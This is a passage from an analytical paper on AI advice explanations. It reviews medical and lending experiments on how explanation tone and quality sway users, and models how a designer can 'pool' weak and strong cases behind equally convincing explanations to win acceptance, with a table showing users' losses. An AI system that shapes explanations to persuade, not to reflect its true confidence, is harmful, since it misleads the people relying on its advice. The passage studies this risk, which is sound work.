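Responding to these cues can be reasonable, because extra facts and sources can be real evidence and a hesitant tone normally means the speaker is less sure. Tone becomes misleading when the designer chooses it for effect, as Wu and colleagues did by rewriting the same content in three tones.

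Wu and colleagues' experiment can't show whether people accept too much wrong advice, because the AI was always right about the factual claims, though they didn't tell participants this. Accuracy on those claims rose from 63% to 80%, so people were still wrong a fifth of the time after reading a correct answer. The 80% may be slightly too high, because the researchers excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the claims right, and those people must often have disregarded the AI.

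Some participants misunderstood which side the AI was on. Participants' beliefs moved away from the AI's actual position in 19% of all responses, and away from the position they thought it had taken in 12%.

### Who is misled

Three other medical studies suggest that expertise and the quality of the explanation both matter. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with an AI whose predictions and explanations could each be wrong. Explanations improved their performance when good ones came with right predictions and bad ones with wrong predictions. A good explanation of a wrong prediction misled them, and a bad explanation of a right one discouraged them from accepting it. People therefore use the quality of an explanation as a clue to whether the advice is right. This is sensible if bad advice tends to come with bad explanations, but a pooling designer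 prevents that pattern.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared how members of the public and primary-care doctors judged skin conditions with AI help. Explanations from a language model made the public more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Experienced doctors benefited in both cases. When the advice was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw it before forming their own view. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the lead author says the people who could gain the most from AI are often the most easily misled by it.

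The evidence least favourable to explanations comes from *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. If correct explanations added nothing, any tool that sometimes misled people would lower their accuracy on average. This could not happen to a rational user who knew how often the tool misled people. But a trial of this size could have missed a modest benefit, such as the 6.3-point gain that Khanna and colleagues found.

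### What participants know about the policy

The theory concerns users who know the explanation policy, but participants in most of these experiments didn't know it. Khanna and colleagues told their students that the AI was more than 70% accurate and could be wrong, but not how it produced its explanations, or that its explanation for a wrong answer might be as convincing as one for a right answer. A student who assumed that the AI explained its good advice better than its bad advice would have been mistaken about the policy, even if her reasoning was sound.

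The loan-specialist experiment came closer, because each message stated whether the score was above or below a given cutoff. Those specialists gave the AI too little weight. The stated cutoff may not be why they differed from the medical students, because they were also experienced professionals and saw scores without written reasons. In a direct test, researchers would give some users a strong explanation for every case with confidence above 0.4, and tell them this rule and how common each level of confidence is. The researchers could then lower the cutoff and check whether users stop accepting the advice when the average confidence of the cases above it falls below the users' threshold for accepting.

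### Pooling beyond the rational limit

If users trust explanations too much, the designer can pool more cases than the rational limit allows, as with the user who accepted an average confidence of 0.66 although her true threshold was 0.7. More generally, suppose the user in the running example overestimates the accuracy of whatever she sees by *d*. She then accepts any pool whose true average is at least 0.7 − *d*, and the designer can lower the cutoff to

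c = 2(0.7 − d) − 1 = 0.4 − 2d.

Each point of overestimation lowers the cutoff by two points. She accepts 0.6 + 2*d* of all cases and loses an average of *d* on each.

| Overestimate | Best cutoff for the designer | Acceptance | User's gain per case, pooling | User's gain per case, exact confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 60% | 0 | 0.045 |
| 4 points | 0.32 | 68% | −0.027 | 0.044 |
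| 13 points | 0.14 | 86% | −0.112 | 0.037 |
| 20 points | 0 | 100% | −0.200 | 0.025 |

Without the tool she would reject everything and gain nothing, so any overestimate leaves her worse off than having no advice. The 4 points are roughly what explanations added in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, and the 13 points are their students' total overestimate. These figures are only a rough guide here, because exam cases with five answers differ from a choice to accept or reject. In their model, an explanation multiplies the odds that the advice is right instead of adding a fixed number of points. On that assumption, the total overestimate would bring the cutoff close to zero.

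The same mistake harms her much less if she sees the exact confidence (last column), because she then wrongly accepts only cases just below her threshold. Under pooling, the designer chooses the cutoff to take full advantage of her mistake.

Overestimation also makes commitment less necessary. In the earlier example of a policy that binds only some of the time, the policy had to bind in 82% of cases before a rational user accepted anything. If the user overestimates by 13 points, it has to bind in only 43%. If the user overestimates by 20 points, the designer needs no policy and can show the strong explanation every time.

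More careful users can protect the others, as long as everyone gets the same version of the tool. Suppose half the users are rational doctors and half are patients who overestimate by 13 points. The designer's best single policy has a cutoff of 0.4, because the doctors would stop accepting the advice if it were lower. With this cutoff, the patients break even. If the designer can give patients their own version, its cutoff falls to 0.14 and the patients lose 0.112 per case.
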